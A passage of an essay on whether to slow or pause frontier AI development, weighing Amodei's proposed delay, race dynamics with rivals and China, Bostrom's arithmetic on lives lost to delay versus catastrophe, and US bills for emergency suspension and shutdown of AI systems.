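Anthropic could still lose its position because of the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead China by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If rivals continue at full speed, a delay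 at one company mostly changes which company is ahead. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives this as the reason for coordination in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

Amodei offers a partial answer, which he calls a "race to the top". He thinks a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff, so its competitors copy it. For example, on the day Anthropic announced that it would let in evaluators, OpenAI promised to do the same. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a lead, so this is only weak evidence that competitors would copy a delay. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

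Competition with China makes coordination harder. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent the theft of American models, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He is also asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts Chinese industry, and China might refuse. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for more caution than Amodei proposes. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part. If Amodei would not, then competition with China is not his main reason for rejecting a pause.

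### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to haste

A slowdown would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

Nick Bostrom weighs such losses against the risk of catastrophe in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left to live. Suppose also that safe superintelligence would end aging, so that everyone kept the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If $p$ is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

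$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

By this measure, building superintelligence would be better than never building it, even with a 90% chance of killing everyone. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only ten years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 20%.

The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most people in this dispute are arguing about delay. By a similar calculation, a delay is worthwhile if it saves more people from catastrophe than die in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. The next table keeps that rate constant for simplicity and starts from an invented 20% risk of catastrophe.

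| Length of delay | Share of people who live to see superintelligence built | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.3% | 19.4% |
| 2 years | 98.5% | 18.8% |
| 10 years | 93% | 13.7% |
| 20 years | 86% | 7% |

If Amodei is right that a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, such a delay easily passes this test. A delay of more than about 30 years would fail it even if it removed the risk completely. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from living, while a delay would not.

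Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. His reasoning favors pausing once researchers have the actual system to study. Christiano's worry about theft applies most strongly at that point, so a late pause is a good plan only if companies have already fixed their security.

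### Who would control the brake

Whoever can stop AI development has great power over the companies and everyone who depends on them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI trustworthy but not about how to do the same for regulators. He also expects large companies to shape the rules and use them to keep out competitors. The first objection is hard to answer, since an official who can halt a dangerous model could also halt one that embarrasses the government. Exempting small companies from the rules would make it harder to use them against competitors, but only until one of those companies trained a frontier model.

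The bills in Congress would distribute this power differently. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft covering companies that have trained a frontier model and earn at least \$500 million a year. The draft would also override state laws on model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act, introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. Both acts are designed more for stopping AI in an emergency than for limiting the usual pace of development.

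Sanders and Casar's ban would go much further. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", a phrase that courts could read very broadly or very narrowly, since AI already exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others. Amodei was still asking Congress for a law at the end of November. He wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to let people sue companies for harm they cause even if the companies complied with it.

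Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology suggests a different objection. If hospitals and courts take decades to change, society already has time to adapt, and a six-month pause in training would make little difference. This is a good argument against a pause meant to protect jobs, but not against one meant to prevent hacking. Slow diffusion would also mean that a pause does less harm. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganize around AI, getting a better model six months late may hardly delay the benefit to its patients.
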